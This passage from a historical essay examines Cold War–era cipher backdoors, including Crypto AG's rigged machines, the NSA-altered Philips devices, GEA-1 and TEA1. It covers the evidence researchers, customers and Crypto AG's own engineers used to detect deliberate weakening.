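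After reverse-engineering the algorithm, Crypto Museum concluded that only 32 of the 64 key bits make a difference. Each key bit doubles the number of possible keys, so removing 32 bits divides that number by 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The museum gives the example of a computer that needs a year to search all 64-bit keys. The same computer would search all 32-bit keys in about 0.007 seconds.

In a second analysis, *NSA's Backdoor of the PX1000-Cr*, Marsiske reconstructed the algorithm from the contents of the terminal's memory chips, which the museum had published. The user types a key of 16 characters, but the program keeps only the last four bits of each, 64 bits in total. In the terminal's character code, A and Q end in the same four bits, so typing one instead of the other doesn't change the encryption.

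The program spreads these bits over a 128-bit block by writing almost every group of four next to its opposite, so that 0011 becomes 11000011. The block contains four shift registers of 32, 31, 29 and 27 bits. A nonlinear function combines their output, six bits at a time, with material from the key and from the last four encrypted characters.

Marsiske grew suspicious when he saw how the cipher loads its key. Half of the registers' starting position mirrors the other half, so a codebreaker who recovered the registers' contents and ran them backwards would recognize the starting position at once. Another part of the cipher starts with bytes that can take only 16 values instead of 256. But he could not turn these oddities into an attack, and he spent many hours failing to work out how the registers moved.

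He found the key without having to understand them. He converted every step of the program into equations and gave the equations to a solver, a general-purpose program that searches for values that satisfy many conditions at once. The first answer took nearly two minutes and was wrong. After several days of corrections, the solver found the right key in 50 seconds, or in less than four seconds with some of the work done in advance.

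Marsiske writes that 17 bytes of encrypted text are enough to recover the key. An attacker can guess the first character, which gives the width of the text, and ordinary characters never use their eighth bit. If the rest of the message is unknown, that makes about two dozen known bits in 17 bytes, too few to single out even a 32-bit key. The solver presumably also needs some of the original wording, which would make this a known-plaintext attack.

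He takes his result as confirmation of a backdoor, because he could not mount a similar attack on DES. But the attack by itself shows only that the cipher is weak. He says he does not know whether the NSA had such a solver in the 1980s, so his attack may differ from the one the designers intended. His article also does not arrive at the museum's figure of 32 bits. The evidence of intent is mostly in the terminal's history. The NSA, whose job was to read other people's messages, had a strong cipher taken off the market and supplied a weak one to replace it.

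### A second Philips device and its matching checksum

The most recent analysis, *Description of the NSA manipulated SBT algorithm* (stf, 2024, still a draft), gives another figure for an NSA-altered Philips cipher, about 80 bits cut to 56. This figure is for a different device, the Philips UA-8295, so it doesn't contradict the figure of 32 out of 64. The UA-8295 had also used DES until somebody replaced its program.

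On the UA-8295, the user enters 15 characters from a set of 40, which allows 40¹⁵ keys, or just under 80 bits. Before encrypting, the program scrambles these characters into a message key of only 56 bits. Everything else the cipher uses after that is either fixed or easy to calculate from what the device sends. An attacker can therefore ignore the 15 characters and search for the message key, which takes about 2²⁴, or 17 million, times less work.

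But a DES key is also 56 bits long, so replacing DES would not have given the NSA a shorter key to search. There is probably a further shortcut, which stf has not found. Solving equations worked well on the PX-1000, but here it was slower than trying keys. The analysis does describe one odd step. At the start of every message, the cipher returns to the same fixed state and produces its first block from it, before mixing in the number that is supposed to make each message different. A codebreaker might have been able to prepare a large table for that fixed state in advance, but this is speculation.

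That number is itself a weakness because it has only 4,096 possible values. Two messages with the same key and the same number share a keystream. According to stf, the chance of such a pair reaches 50 per cent after 64 messages. An exact calculation gives about 76, which is still very few for a busy office. The device gets the number from a simple timer, a poor source of randomness. This is an ordinary programming mistake, so an inspector who found it would have learned nothing about the NSA. The chip also has a built-in default key, but the original DES version has the same one, so that flaw at least did not arrive with the new algorithm.

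Whoever altered the chip also kept its checksum the same. A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from its own contents so that a technician can detect damage. The UA-8295 appears to add up the program's bytes from a fixed starting value and keep only the last eight bits of the total, so its checksum has only 256 possible values. A new cipher would normally change the total. The altered chip uses a starting value of 18 instead of 171, and Crypto Museum had already noticed that the two versions give the same checksum. The altered chip also has one changed byte in a part of the memory that the program never uses, and the draft suggests that this change was also meant to preserve the checksum.

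Somebody evidently wanted the checksums of the original and altered chips to match, perhaps to deceive anyone who checked, or perhaps only to avoid changing the factory's test equipment. Either way, a technician who compared checksums would have concluded that the chips were identical. A byte-by-byte comparison shows the difference immediately, since the main altered region is about 1,300 bytes long, but a customer who bought only the altered version had no original chip to compare it with.

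### GEA-1: could the flaw be an accident?

GEA-1 encrypted mobile phone data connections under GPRS, a standard from the 1990s. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed the cipher and kept it secret. More than twenty years later, an anonymous source gave the algorithm to Christof Beierle and his colleagues, a team from Germany, France and Norway, who confirmed that it was genuine and analysed it. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) summarizes their findings.

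The cipher has a 64-bit key and three shift registers, and a nonlinear function combines the registers' outputs. When the phone starts to encrypt, it uses the key to fill the registers. If the three fillings were independent, a codebreaker would have to consider every combination. In GEA-1, two of the three are almost identical, so a codebreaker who has guessed one has nearly guessed the other. *Intentional Flaw in GPRS Encryption Algorithm GEA-1* (Schneier, 2021) gives the effective key length as 40 bits. That shortens the search by a factor of 2²⁴, as in the UA-8295, but here only about a trillion keys remain.

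The flaw lies in how the registers interact with the way the phone loads the key, so an inspector who examined each register separately would have found nothing. It also does not resemble a crude error such as a key that is too short. Schneier quotes the team's judgement that this interaction is "highly unlikely to occur by chance".

The team used experiments to estimate how likely such keys were to arise by chance. Beierle compared the odds to getting all six numbers right in the German lottery twice in a row. There are 13,983,816 ways to pick six numbers out of 49, so the odds of winning twice in a row are about 1 in 200 trillion.

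The odds may make the flaw look more suspicious than it is, because the researchers calculated them after they had found it. Anyone who studies a cipher for months will notice some oddity that looks improbable in hindsight. But even if a million other flaws would have seemed equally suspicious, the odds of finding one of them by chance would still be about 1 in 200 million.

A more serious difficulty is that engineers do not choose registers at random. The calculation rules out an unlucky random choice, but not an honest design rule that happened to produce the same result. For that to happen, though, two registers and the loading procedure would all have had to fit together in just the wrong way. The number 40 also suggests a motive. Until 1996, as Schneier and colleagues note, American companies generally exported software with 40-bit keys because exporting anything stronger required special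 government permission. A European designer in the 1990s who wanted to satisfy the authorities might well have aimed for the same figure. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher whom Motherboard consulted for *Bombshell Report Finds Phone Network Encryption Was Deliberately Weakened*, thought the analysis was sound.

The same team studied the successor, GEA-2, and found that it does not have this flaw. They did find another practical attack, and they consider GEA-2 hardly more secure than GEA-1. Gregor Leander, one of the team, saw no sign of intentional weakening and assumes that GEA-2 was a genuine attempt to do better. A phone user would have been in much the same danger with either cipher, so the damage a flaw does is weak evidence of whether anyone planted it. The researchers could tell the two cases apart only because they had the complete design of both ciphers.

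Both ciphers were also hard to remove from use. The standard banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but in 2021 the team still found it in current Android and iPhone models.

### TEA1: a weakness that the designers admit

TETRA is a European radio standard that police, emergency services and some armies use in more than 100 countries. ETSI published the standard but kept its encryption algorithms secret. These included TEA2, for European services, and TEA1, for export and civilian users. Both officially had 80-bit keys.

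In 2021 researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, found that TEA1 internally reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits. They made this public in 2023 and described their paper, *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), as the first thorough public analysis of TETRA's security. According to Crypto Museum, they needed one minute to break the cipher on an ordinary laptop and 12 hours on a laptop from 1998. An 80-bit key has 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, times as many possible values as a 32-bit key, so searching them all at the same speed would have taken the modern laptop more than 500 million years.

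The danger goes beyond eavesdropping. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) reports the researchers' warning that TETRA does not authenticate individual transmissions, so an attacker who gets a radio accepted on the network can send false messages.

The designers have explained what they did in this case, so we don't have to infer their intent from the mathematics. Philips Crypto of Eindhoven developed the algorithm for ETSI in 1996 and 1997. One of its developers told Crypto Museum that they had to shorten the key to get permission to export the cipher, and that the reduction was in ETSI's specification and clearly visible in the code. Brian Murgatroyd of ETSI also discussed the reasons for the weakening with the journalist Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*.

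This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the engineers sneaked something in, but it is less help to the customers, who could not see the code. Other members of ETSI's expert group evaluated the algorithm, but no outside cryptographer did, and customers had only the official figure of 80 bits to rely on. According to Zetter, the police forces and armies that used TETRA assumed it was secure.

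American diplomats seem to have had a fair idea of the cipher's real strength at least 15 years before Midnight Blue worked it out. Hackaday mentions a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006, about Italian plans to sell TETRA equipment to Iran, that describes the encryption as "less than 40-bits".

TEA1 also strengthens the case against GEA-1. ETSI was responsible for both ciphers, and a TEA1 developer says that export rules forced the reduction in its key. Schneier dates GEA-1 to 1998, and it would not be surprising if ETSI had applied similar rules to a cipher for mobile phones a year or so after TEA1. GEA-1's weakness was better hidden, however. A competent reader of TEA1's code would have seen the short key, while someone with GEA-1's full design still had a difficult mathematical problem to solve.

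### Hidden, deniable or exclusive

Schneier and colleagues compare sabotaged ciphers on ten properties, three of which apply directly to Crypto AG. *Undetectability* is how much work it takes to find the weakness. Finding it might take only some tests on the output, or it might require reading the program or coming up with a new mathematical idea. *Plausible deniability* is how easily the weakness can pass for an honest mistake after someone finds it. *Control* is how well the saboteur can prevent others from using the weakness, even once it is public.

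The survey rates several cases, and its authors admit that the ratings are subjective.

| Weakness | Undetectability | Deniability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotus Notes: part of every key goes to the NSA | Low | Low | High |
| Dual EC: constants with a possible secret relation | Medium | Low | High |
| Debian: two deleted lines of code | High | High | Low |
| Any cipher that its designer made easy to break | High | Medium | Low |

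The export version of Lotus Notes, an office program from the 1990s, used 64-bit keys, but it encrypted 24 of the bits so that only the NSA could read them, and attached the result to each message. The NSA then had to search only 40 bits, rather than the 64 that everybody else faced. This gave the agency exclusive access, but the program's maker described the arrangement in its documentation and even advertised it.

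Dual EC is a random number generator that the American standards institute, NIST, approved. It relies on two constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that lets them predict its future output. Without that number, predicting the output would require solving a problem that mathematicians consider infeasible. The NSA allegedly chose the constants. Within a few years, cryptographers noticed that such a secret number could exist, and nobody could give an innocent reason for having one.

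The Debian case was almost certainly an accident. In 2006 a volunteer working on the Debian operating system removed two lines of code that a debugging tool had flagged. Without them, the software could generate only 32,767 different key pairs. The code was public, but nobody noticed the problem for two years. A saboteur who made the same change could credibly have called it an accident, but once the flaw was known, criminals could exploit it as easily as a government could.

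None of these four weaknesses scores high in all three columns, because keeping a weakness exclusive conflicts with making it look like a mistake. To keep it exclusive, the designer has to build in something like a lock, which an honest product would not need. A weakness that looks like a mistake has no lock, so anyone who finds it can use it. Four examples do not prove that the conflict is unavoidable, but the reasoning applies to many other designs.

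The BND required that a rigged algorithm escape the usual statistical tests and pass for an error. These requirements cover undetectability and deniability, but not control over who else can exploit the weakness. In practice the partners relied on having bigger computers and more experience than their customers, and rival services did break some of the ciphers. The designers of the PX-1000, GEA-1 and TEA1 had only the same temporary protection, and an ordinary laptop can now break at least two of these ciphers. Leander calls such backdoors useless to the services that want them, because any other attacker can exploit them too. That seems too strong for Crypto AG, whose owners read other governments' messages for decades before their advantage ran out.

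A weakness can stay hidden longer if finding it takes better mathematics than the customer has, rather than better computers. Schneier and colleagues cite work by Rijmen and Preneel on ciphers with a hidden weakness that would be practically impossible to detect even with the full design. This makes the claims for Widman's 1981 algorithm somewhat easier to believe, but it isn't evidence that he used such a method. Schneier and colleagues also warn that university researchers tend to rediscover what secret services know. IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attack, when they worked on DES in the 1970s, and academics later rediscovered it independently. A weakness that no customer could detect in 1981 might therefore be easy for students to find twenty years later.

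Some designers try to prevent suspicion by showing where their choices came from. If a cipher needs arbitrary constants, they may take them from the digits of π so that nobody can accuse them of choosing values that hide a weakness. Unexplained constants that look random are a warning sign, though an honest engineer may have seen no need to explain them. An inspector can check where the constants came from only if the supplier discloses the algorithm and the reasons for its design.

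Without such an explanation, a sound version of the same product helps an inspector most. The original DES chips made the changes to the Philips devices easy to see. Sound versions of Crypto AG's machines existed too, but the governments that owned them had little reason to show them to anyone else.

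## What customers and rival codebreakers discovered

Between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, at least eight governments complained to Crypto AG about weak ciphers: Argentina, Austria, Chile, Egypt, Italy, South Africa, Syria and Yugoslavia. Most of what outsiders know about these complaints comes from the CIA and BND histories, as reported by Crypto Museum. Both agencies saw complaints as a threat to the operation, so the record contains a good deal about how the company calmed each customer but very little about how the customer had found the flaw. It contains hardly anything about South Africa's complaint beyond the country's name.

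| Customer and machine | Complaint | Company's answer | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria and Yugoslavia, MCC-314 | 1974, 1978 or both | A repair by its own engineers | Yugoslavia remained a customer |
| Italy and Egypt, H-460 | 1976 | A stronger cipher, different for each country | Sent the machines in for the change |
| Syria, CSE-280 | 1976 | A repair by its own engineer | Used the repaired machine |
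| Egypt, T-450 | Autumn 1978 | The NSA's repair | Took it, kept complaining, later turned to Mils |
| Argentine Navy, HC-500 | June 1979 | The NSA's repair | Took it and asked for silence |
| Chile, probably HC-500 | Undated, after Widman's arrival | The promise of an exclusive cipher | Gave up its plan to buy from Datotek |
| Argentina, HC-500 | After the 1982 war | Blamed the voice scramblers | Kept buying |

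### Complaints of the 1970s

The MCC-314, which encrypted many channels at once, sold mainly to armies. The Austrians and Yugoslavs both found the weakness that German codebreakers had put into it, but the reported dates conflict. Crypto Museum's page on the machine dates the discovery and a prompt repair to 1974. The museum's history of the operation also gives 1974 in one place, and credits the repair to Peter Frutiger, the head of research. Elsewhere, the same history describes a visit by two Crypto AG employees to Belgrade in late November 1978, when the Yugoslavs showed them a "solution", the codebreakers' term for a working method of breaking a cipher. In December, two NSA people flew to Frankfurt with a repair and were shocked to learn that the company's engineers had already given the customer their own.

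These may be two separate episodes. Frutiger left the company in March 1977, so he cannot have made a repair in 1978. The Yugoslavs may have broken his improved version or had machines he never improved. But the stories are suspiciously alike, and one of them may have the wrong year. Jürg Spörndli, a former engineer whose 2020 interview Crypto Museum cites, also seems to have remembered the Yugoslav discovery as happening in 1974.

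By 1976 Italy and Egypt knew that the H-460's cipher was weak, and both demanded an explanation. Heinz Wagner, a former Siemens manager who had become chief executive in January 1976 and whose only background in cryptography was a course at the NSA, won them over. The company then fitted the NSA's stronger but still breakable cryptologic. The Italian army had already returned its first machines as unreliable, so the weak cipher could pass for another unintended defect.

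The T-450, the teleprinter version, had a similar cryptologic, but the company apparently did not offer Egypt the same improvement for it, and the Egyptians had to complain again in the autumn of 1978. Spörndli had meanwhile written a change that would have made the machine's messages unreadable to eavesdroppers, but after a quarrel inside the company, Egypt received the NSA's milder fix instead. An honest supplier that learned of a flaw in one product would have checked a similar one, so the two-year gap was some evidence of dishonesty, though a customer could just as easily have blamed poor service.

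Syria's complaint about the CSE-280 surprised the owners. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA noticed Frutiger's repair only in late 1976, when it suddenly could no longer read Syrian messages. Syria and the users of the MCC-314 seem to have fared best, in both cases because engineers repaired the machine before the owners could supply a weaker repair.

In June 1979 the Argentine Navy discovered the weakness in the HC-500 that Spörndli had found in Zug four months earlier, and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. The military government was then killing prisoners by throwing them from aircraft over the sea, and Wagner was afraid of being killed the same way. He immediately offered the NSA's repair. The Argentines accepted it, but they also wanted to be able to attack their neighbours' messages, and a promise that the company would not tell those neighbours about the flaw.

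The CIA suspected that Frutiger, by then a disgruntled former employee, had tipped off the Argentines, but nobody proved it. If he did, the navy's codebreakers deserve less credit than they usually get.

### Chile, and Argentina after the Falklands War

When Chile complained, it threatened to buy from Datotek, an American rival. Kjell-Ove Widman, by then Crypto AG's scientific adviser, replied that Datotek would not get an export licence. He was confident because the NSA influenced those licensing decisions and would back him up. He then promised the Chileans a more secure cipher made only for them, and they remained customers.

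Argentina fought Britain over the Falkland Islands for ten weeks in 1982, and learned after the war that American and British services had broken its communications. The Argentines had trusted the HC-500 since its repair in 1979. They were furious and called Widman to Buenos Aires to explain.

Widman blamed the Argentines' voice scramblers, the Datotek DV-505 and Crypto AG's own CRM-008. Both used analogue technology, which was notoriously insecure, and he conceded that the enemy had broken them. He said the HC-500 was digital and absolutely secure. He was bluffing, but half of what he said was true, and after a long debate the Argentines accepted it and kept buying.

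The Argentines had grounds to doubt that a leaky voice scrambler was to blame. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020), an article based largely on sources in Dutch intelligence, gives the usual explanation that Ted Rowlands, a member of Parliament, alerted Argentina on 3 April 1982 by revealing in the House of Commons that Britain was reading Argentine diplomatic messages. Such messages normally travel as text, through cipher machines, so the scrambler would not explain how Britain read them. In a rival story told in Dutch intelligence circles, the Argentines shot down a British pilot who carried information that could only have come from their own messages.

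During the war, the Argentines had acted as if the cipher machines were the problem. They could not replace the equipment quickly, so they began changing keys every hour instead of every three days. This left a codebreaker with about 1/72 as much text under each key, which might be too little for an attack to work. Jacobs writes that the change made codebreaking much harder. Unlike the repairs, changing keys more often did not depend on the supplier's honesty, and the Argentines could do it without knowing what the flaw was.

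### The company's usual answer

Widman calmed customers by agreeing with them. He discussed the weaknesses openly, explained that the cipher design dated from long before he joined the firm, and promised to fix it. This was all true, but he left out that the firm's owners would be able to read the new cipher too, though usually with more effort. Wagner had handled customers in much the same way before him, but relied more on charm than Widman did and less on mathematics.

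The answer worked because an honest company would have given it too. Electronic ciphers were new around 1970, and many were weak by accident. Suppose a customer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its supplier is cheating, and that an inspector would find a weakness in nine out of ten rigged machines and five out of ten honest ones. Finding a weakness would then raise the probability of cheating to only about 17 per cent.

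A government that knew about the weaknesses in the MCC-314, the CSE-280, the H-460 and the HC-500, and treated them as independent, would have reached about 54 per cent using the same invented figures. The weaknesses were not quite independent, because the MCC-314 and the CSE-280 used a similar cryptologic. Still, anyone who saw all the complaints together would have had much better reason for suspicion than any single customer. The company was well placed to see them all. Its customers often targeted each other and did not want to share their findings, as Argentina's request for silence illustrates.

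A repair was no easier to judge than the original machine. The customer could repeat its old attack and see that it now failed, but this didn't show that other attacks would fail too. If a customer's codebreakers can manage a billion trial decryptions and the NSA a million billion, a repaired machine that takes somewhere between those two numbers to break will satisfy the customer and remain readable to the NSA. That millionfold range means the designer does not need to be very precise.

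The complaints also showed the company how skilled its customers were. When the Egyptians kept complaining in the early 1980s, Widman questioned them and found that they were criticizing features unrelated to security. He concluded that they were guessing. The Yugoslavs had revealed their skill by showing their visitors a complete solution. Explaining findings in full helps an honest supplier fix the right thing, but a dishonest supplier learns exactly what the next version has to withstand.

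The Swiss army's cryptographers examined the CVX-396 and found that its algorithm, which the CIA and BND had approved for export, was far too weak. They called the company's experts to Bern, where, Spörndli recalled, the federal cryptologist told them, "We know what you are doing, we know about the double game". The army let the company submit a better algorithm, accepted it, and ordered 6,900 units. The Swiss already knew that the company sold different ciphers to different buyers, so they did not have to decide whether the weakness was a mistake. Switzerland was also on the list of countries entitled to the better cipher, so the army could insist on it, whereas the same demand from Egypt would have failed.

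### Why customers stayed

Crypto Museum lists the users of Crypto AG equipment that the NSA was targeting in the late 1980s. The list includes six of the eight governments that had complained: Italy, Egypt, Syria, Yugoslavia, Argentina and Chile. These six still had the company's machines, even though they may not have trusted it.

One reason is that the repairs were useful. A cipher that takes the NSA a great deal of computing time to break is probably safe from a neighbour with a small codebreaking office, and many governments worried more about the neighbour. The Argentines seem to have thought this way in 1979. They wanted to read the messages of the countries around them, and weak machines in those countries' embassies helped Argentina as well as the Americans.

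A dissatisfied customer also had few safe places to go. BND sources told Crypto Museum that Western services tried to gain control over every firm planning to make cipher equipment. They visited new companies and offered help with algorithms and export licences in return for products whose encrypted messages they could read. Klaus Peter Timmann, who ran a small firm near Munich, agreed at once. The BND thought him unpredictable and planted one of its own engineers in his firm. The engineer designed the firm's algorithms for several years.

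Egypt eventually bought from another supplier, as critics of these customers say they should have done. It chose Mils Electronic, an Austrian company that the BND controlled at the time. It is hard to say how much harm this did. Most Mils equipment used one-time tapes, like Brazil's unbreakable CX-52/RT, and Crypto Museum supposes that the intelligence services could influence only the firm's other machines. An Egyptian embassy that bought a Mils machine with one-time tapes may therefore have been safe. "Control" in the museum's list covers anything from a planted engineer to an arrangement nobody can now describe.

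One-time tapes are insecure if reused. Turkey used French one-time-tape machines made by Sagem, but ran the same tapes repeatedly, starting each pass a few steps further along. Codebreakers could exploit this repetition as they would a short period, and many services read Turkey's traffic. Proper use requires a steady supply of fresh tape to every embassy and clerks who always follow the procedure.

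By the 1980s the Turks knew that their system was vulnerable. They already had some Aroflexes, secure machines that Philips had built for NATO, and planned to order more for their diplomats, but NATO rules did not allow this. Siemens sold a civil version, the T-1000/CA, which the Turks turned down, probably because they expected it to be insecure, as it was. The NSA then arranged with a Dutch government agency and Philips for Turkey to receive a special model that looked like a genuine Aroflex but was a modified T-1000/CA inside. Belgium also had the secure Aroflex, but replaced it with the weak civil version for its diplomatic messages. Jacobs does not mention anyone prompting Belgium to do so.

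Customers had a real alternative in Gretag, a Swiss competitor whose new machines the NSA mostly could not read. Crypto Museum's *TC-803* lists Brazil, Venezuela, Argentina, Libya, Morocco and Spain as users of Gretag's first fully electronic machine. Crypto AG's owners treated Gretag as the greatest danger to the operation. A BND officer who wrote about the operation in 2011 described price cuts to keep customers from leaving and smear campaigns against Gretag's equipment. A government that heard bad things about both suppliers could not easily tell which rumours were true. Crypto Museum puts Crypto AG's market share at 80 to 90 per cent, while Jacobs gives 70 to 80 per cent of the non-communist market.

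Even this alternative did not last. The American company AT&T bought Gretag in 1991, after the CIA pushed it to. Just before the sale, Gretag passed its bank encryption business to a new Swiss firm, Omnisec, without knowing that the CIA owned that firm too.

A government could also build its own machines. Saddam Hussein insisted on this, and Crypto AG lost most of its Iraqi business. But the government still had to judge whether its ciphers were secure, and a country without the experts to find Crypto AG's flaws would probably have introduced some of its own.

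### Cuba and the Stasi

From 1984, Cuba could probably break the H-460, or at least some of its messages, according to Crypto Museum. The evidence is a file in the archive of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. In July 1988 a Cuban major sent an East German general an analysis of the machine, and the Cubans also shared software for decrypting its messages.

No American or German partner would have helped the Cubans with this, so they presumably worked from a machine, a manual or intercepted messages. If Crypto Museum is right that all the H-460s went back to the factory after 1976, the Cubans were also reading the repaired version. The repair had protected those customers from Cuba for about seven years. That is respectable for a cipher of the period, but the customers could not have known when the protection ended.

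It is unclear whose messages the Cubans read, or whether the Stasi used the software. By 1988 the H-460 was an old machine. Cuba had also sent the Stasi its work on Gretag's TC-803 in 1983, but nobody knows whether either service broke that machine. The Cubans evidently attacked whatever their targets used, and the surviving file covers the TC-803, which was not rigged, as well as the rigged H-460.

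### The Maximator alliance

Maximator was a secret alliance of five European intelligence services that shared the work of intercepting diplomatic messages from radio and satellites. Denmark started it in 1976 with Sweden and Germany. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. Germany's BND gave its partners the algorithms of the machines it had helped to rig.

Jacobs bases his claim that the alliance existed on three independent Dutch sources, with supporting documents such as the covers of meeting booklets and a sketch of the partners' communication lines in 1990. He often has only one source for details of the Dutch work. Some support has come from German documents. A BND paper of 2012 lists Denmark, France, Britain, Israel, the Netherlands and Sweden among the countries that learned how the machines worked but not who owned the company. *A unique note from the BND about European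 SIGINT alliances* (2020) describes another, a BND employee's handwritten note that a German newspaper published three months after Jacobs's article.

The partners exchanged algorithms but, in principle, not solutions. Each service had to work out how to break a cipher and decrypt the messages itself, so that no partner could feed it invented material. Several services therefore received the full design of a rigged machine and had to find the weakness on their own. TIVC, a fairly small codebreaking organization within the Dutch navy, found the weakness in the HC-500. It claims to have read messages from almost 75 countries over the years, though not all of those countries used Crypto AG machines.

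A common method was the correlation attack. Suppose a machine has three shift registers of 20 bits each and outputs the majority bit. Its output agrees with the first register three times out of four. A codebreaker who has some keystream can ignore the other two registers, try the roughly one million starting positions of the first, and pick the one that matches the keystream about 75 per cent of the time, since wrong positions match only about 50 per cent of the time. Finding all three starting positions this way takes about three million trials, compared with about a billion billion if the registers are tried together.

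The attack requires knowing how the registers are wired, but no secret from the designer, which is why the gift of the algorithms was so valuable. Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach published a fast version in 1989, which annoyed codebreakers who had been using such methods for years. Staffelbach worked for Gretag, which paid for part of the research. According to Jaap van Tuyll, a former Dutch cryptanalyst, the method could not solve Gretag's TC-803 because that machine was more complex.

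### How Britain came to read Argentina's messages

The best-known use of this knowledge came in the Falklands War. In 1982 the Argentine navy and diplomatic service relied on HC-500 machines, whose messages the Dutch could already read. GCHQ, the British codebreaking service, had neglected Argentina and asked European services for help when the war began. A Dutch source who was directly involved told Jacobs that a TIVC specialist travelled to GCHQ and explained how the machines worked, and that the British then found the solution themselves.

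Other accounts differ. Crypto Museum writes that the NSA had refused to help. Miller, following the CIA history, writes that the Reagan administration passed intelligence to Britain, which might mean decrypted messages rather than the method for decrypting them. A BND author wrote in 2009 that the British "of course" had the solutions from the Americans, but this sounds like an assumption. Jacobs suggests that GCHQ asked both Washington and the Dutch, and that the Dutch answered first while Washington was still hesitating over whom to support. That would reconcile most of the accounts, and the Dutch one at least comes from a participant.

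The BND history claims that the operation substantially influenced the outcome of the Falklands War and perhaps decided it. The CIA history more modestly calls the ability to read Argentine messages critical to Britain's success. Both services had an interest in how the operation was judged, and neither history separates the contribution of the cipher machines from that of Britain's other sources.

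The episode also casts some doubt on the claim that Widman's 1981 algorithm withstood an advanced attack and could be read only through a well-hidden shortcut. Crypto Museum writes that the company updated Argentina's machines in 1979 and again in 1981. If the machines used during the war had the second update, the Dutch broke the new cipher within about a year, and the British did so within weeks of learning the design. More likely, some machines still had the older algorithm. The sources also disagree about which models Argentina had. Crypto Museum names the HC-570 and the portable HC-520, while Jacobs names the HC-570 and the HC-550 and says Argentina did not use the HC-520. All three used the same family of algorithms, so the disagreement matters little for the codebreaking.

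There is no public evidence that anyone broke Widman's algorithm without help from a partner in the operation, but a Soviet or Chinese success would probably still be secret. Cuba broke older machines without help from Crypto AG's owners, and the Dutch needed only the design to break them. Anyone who obtains a machine that a customer has lost or sold also has its design.

The Dutch came closer to having a weakness that only they could exploit with the T-1000/CA, whose cipher TIVC had helped Philips to design. Breaking it meant trying 2²⁴, or about 17 million, systems of equations, each with some 150 equations and 110 unknowns. Ordinary computers of the time could not do this, so the Philips research laboratory designed a special chip. A set of 36 chips took 150 steps to deal with each system and ran at a million steps a second, so it could try all 17 million in about 42 minutes. The CIA history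 includes a complaint that the NSA and its German counterpart both had to buy the Dutch device. The device could not break the disguised model that Philips later made for Turkey, but by then computing power had grown enough for the NSA to read that model's messages by other means.

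## What Crypto AG's own engineers saw

Customers had a machine, a manual and whatever the company chose to tell them, while the engineers in Zug had the circuit diagrams, the programs and a factory full of machines to test. Unlike customers, the engineers could also see how management reacted when its own staff offered a stronger cipher. Most of the engineers knew nothing of the CIA or the BND, but at least two still found serious flaws.

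### A hundred characters

Jürg Spörndli, an electrical engineer who spent 16 years at Crypto AG, broke the HC-500 in February 1979 with about 100 characters of known plaintext. According to Crypto Museum, he probably got the idea from a seminar by the American mathematician Martin Hellman.

A hundred characters is roughly one sentence, and an embassy could give that much away by encrypting a statement its government had already published. But needing so little known text does not by itself make a cipher weak. In five-bit teleprinter code, 20 known characters yield 100 bits of keystream, which is about enough to single out one 100-bit key. With a sound cipher, a codebreaker could find that key only by searching some 10³⁰ possibilities. Spörndli discovered that on the HC-500 a codebreaker could calculate the key from the keystream instead.

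In an interview with the Washington Post, which the Daily Herald reprinted, he said that he and his colleague Mengia Caflisch had studied the machine's internal operations "and the dependencies with each step". He did not describe the attack further, but a made-up example shows why dependencies matter. If a machine has a 60-bit key and every step of its keystream depends on all 60 bits, a codebreaker has to search about a billion billion keys. If the first few steps depend on only 12 of the bits, the codebreaker can find those 12 in at most 4,096 trials, go on to the next 12, and have the whole key after about 20,000 trials. An engineer can see which bits enter at which step by reading the program, but a customer who has only the output must guess.

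The accounts differ on who broke which version. Crypto Museum credits Spörndli alone with the discovery of February 1979, and says that Caflisch then broke the repaired version, which the NSA had only just supplied. According to Spörndli, the two of them tested the HC-570, the desktop model of the series, together. The museum also says Caflisch succeeded soon after she arrived, but she joined in early 1978, a year before there was any repair to break. There may have been two breaks, or one that somebody later counted twice. If there were two, the second was more embarrassing for the NSA, which had given up some of its own access for the repair. A second break would also help explain why Widman had such a low opinion of the repair.

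Spörndli said that such poor security was far from unusual in the company's products, whose algorithms "always looked fishy".

### Better ciphers that the owners did not want

In 1978 the owners rejected Spörndli's cryptologic for Egypt's T-450 in favour of the NSA's milder repair. Crypto Museum calls Spörndli's version completely impenetrable. (Elsewhere on the same page the museum dates Spörndli's work to 1967. This must be a slip, since the T-450 did not come out until 1969.)

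Caflisch caused more trouble. She had spent several years in the United States as a radio-astronomy researcher for the University of Maryland, and Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, was delighted to hire her. NSA officials warned at once that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". For a new data encryptor, the HC-740, she soon designed a cipher that the agency did not expect to be able to read. When the NSA found out, in late 1978, it quickly developed a replacement chip that would make the machine's messages readable, but production had gone too far to stop fifty machines from leaving the factory with Caflisch's cipher. The company sold them to banks, which were not intelligence targets, and put the rigged algorithm into the rest of the run.

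In the Daily Herald's version, company executives rather than the NSA discovered the problem. In both versions, the owners learned about a strong cipher only after the factory had started building it, so their control over in-house designs must have been fairly loose. No one has published Spörndli's or Caflisch's design. "Impenetrable" means that the NSA of the late 1970s did not think it could break them, which is a high standard but doesn't prove that they were unbreakable.

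These two episodes gave the engineers evidence that customers never had. A weak cipher can have many innocent explanations, such as a tired colleague's mistake or a bad supplier. A firm that sells security has far fewer innocent reasons to reject a stronger cipher that its own staff have already written. In the earlier example, finding one weakness raised a customer's suspicion of cheating from 10 per cent to only about 17. Suppose an engineer also starts at 10 per cent, and that nine in ten rigged firms would replace a strong in-house cipher with a weaker one from outside, while one in ten honest firms would do the same, perhaps because of export rules or to stay compatible with older machines. One such swap would raise the probability of cheating to 50 per cent, and a second, if independent of the first, would raise it to 90 per cent.

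The figures are invented, and the two swaps were hardly independent, because a single export rule could explain both. Wagner gave the engineers a similar explanation.

### Frutiger's repairs

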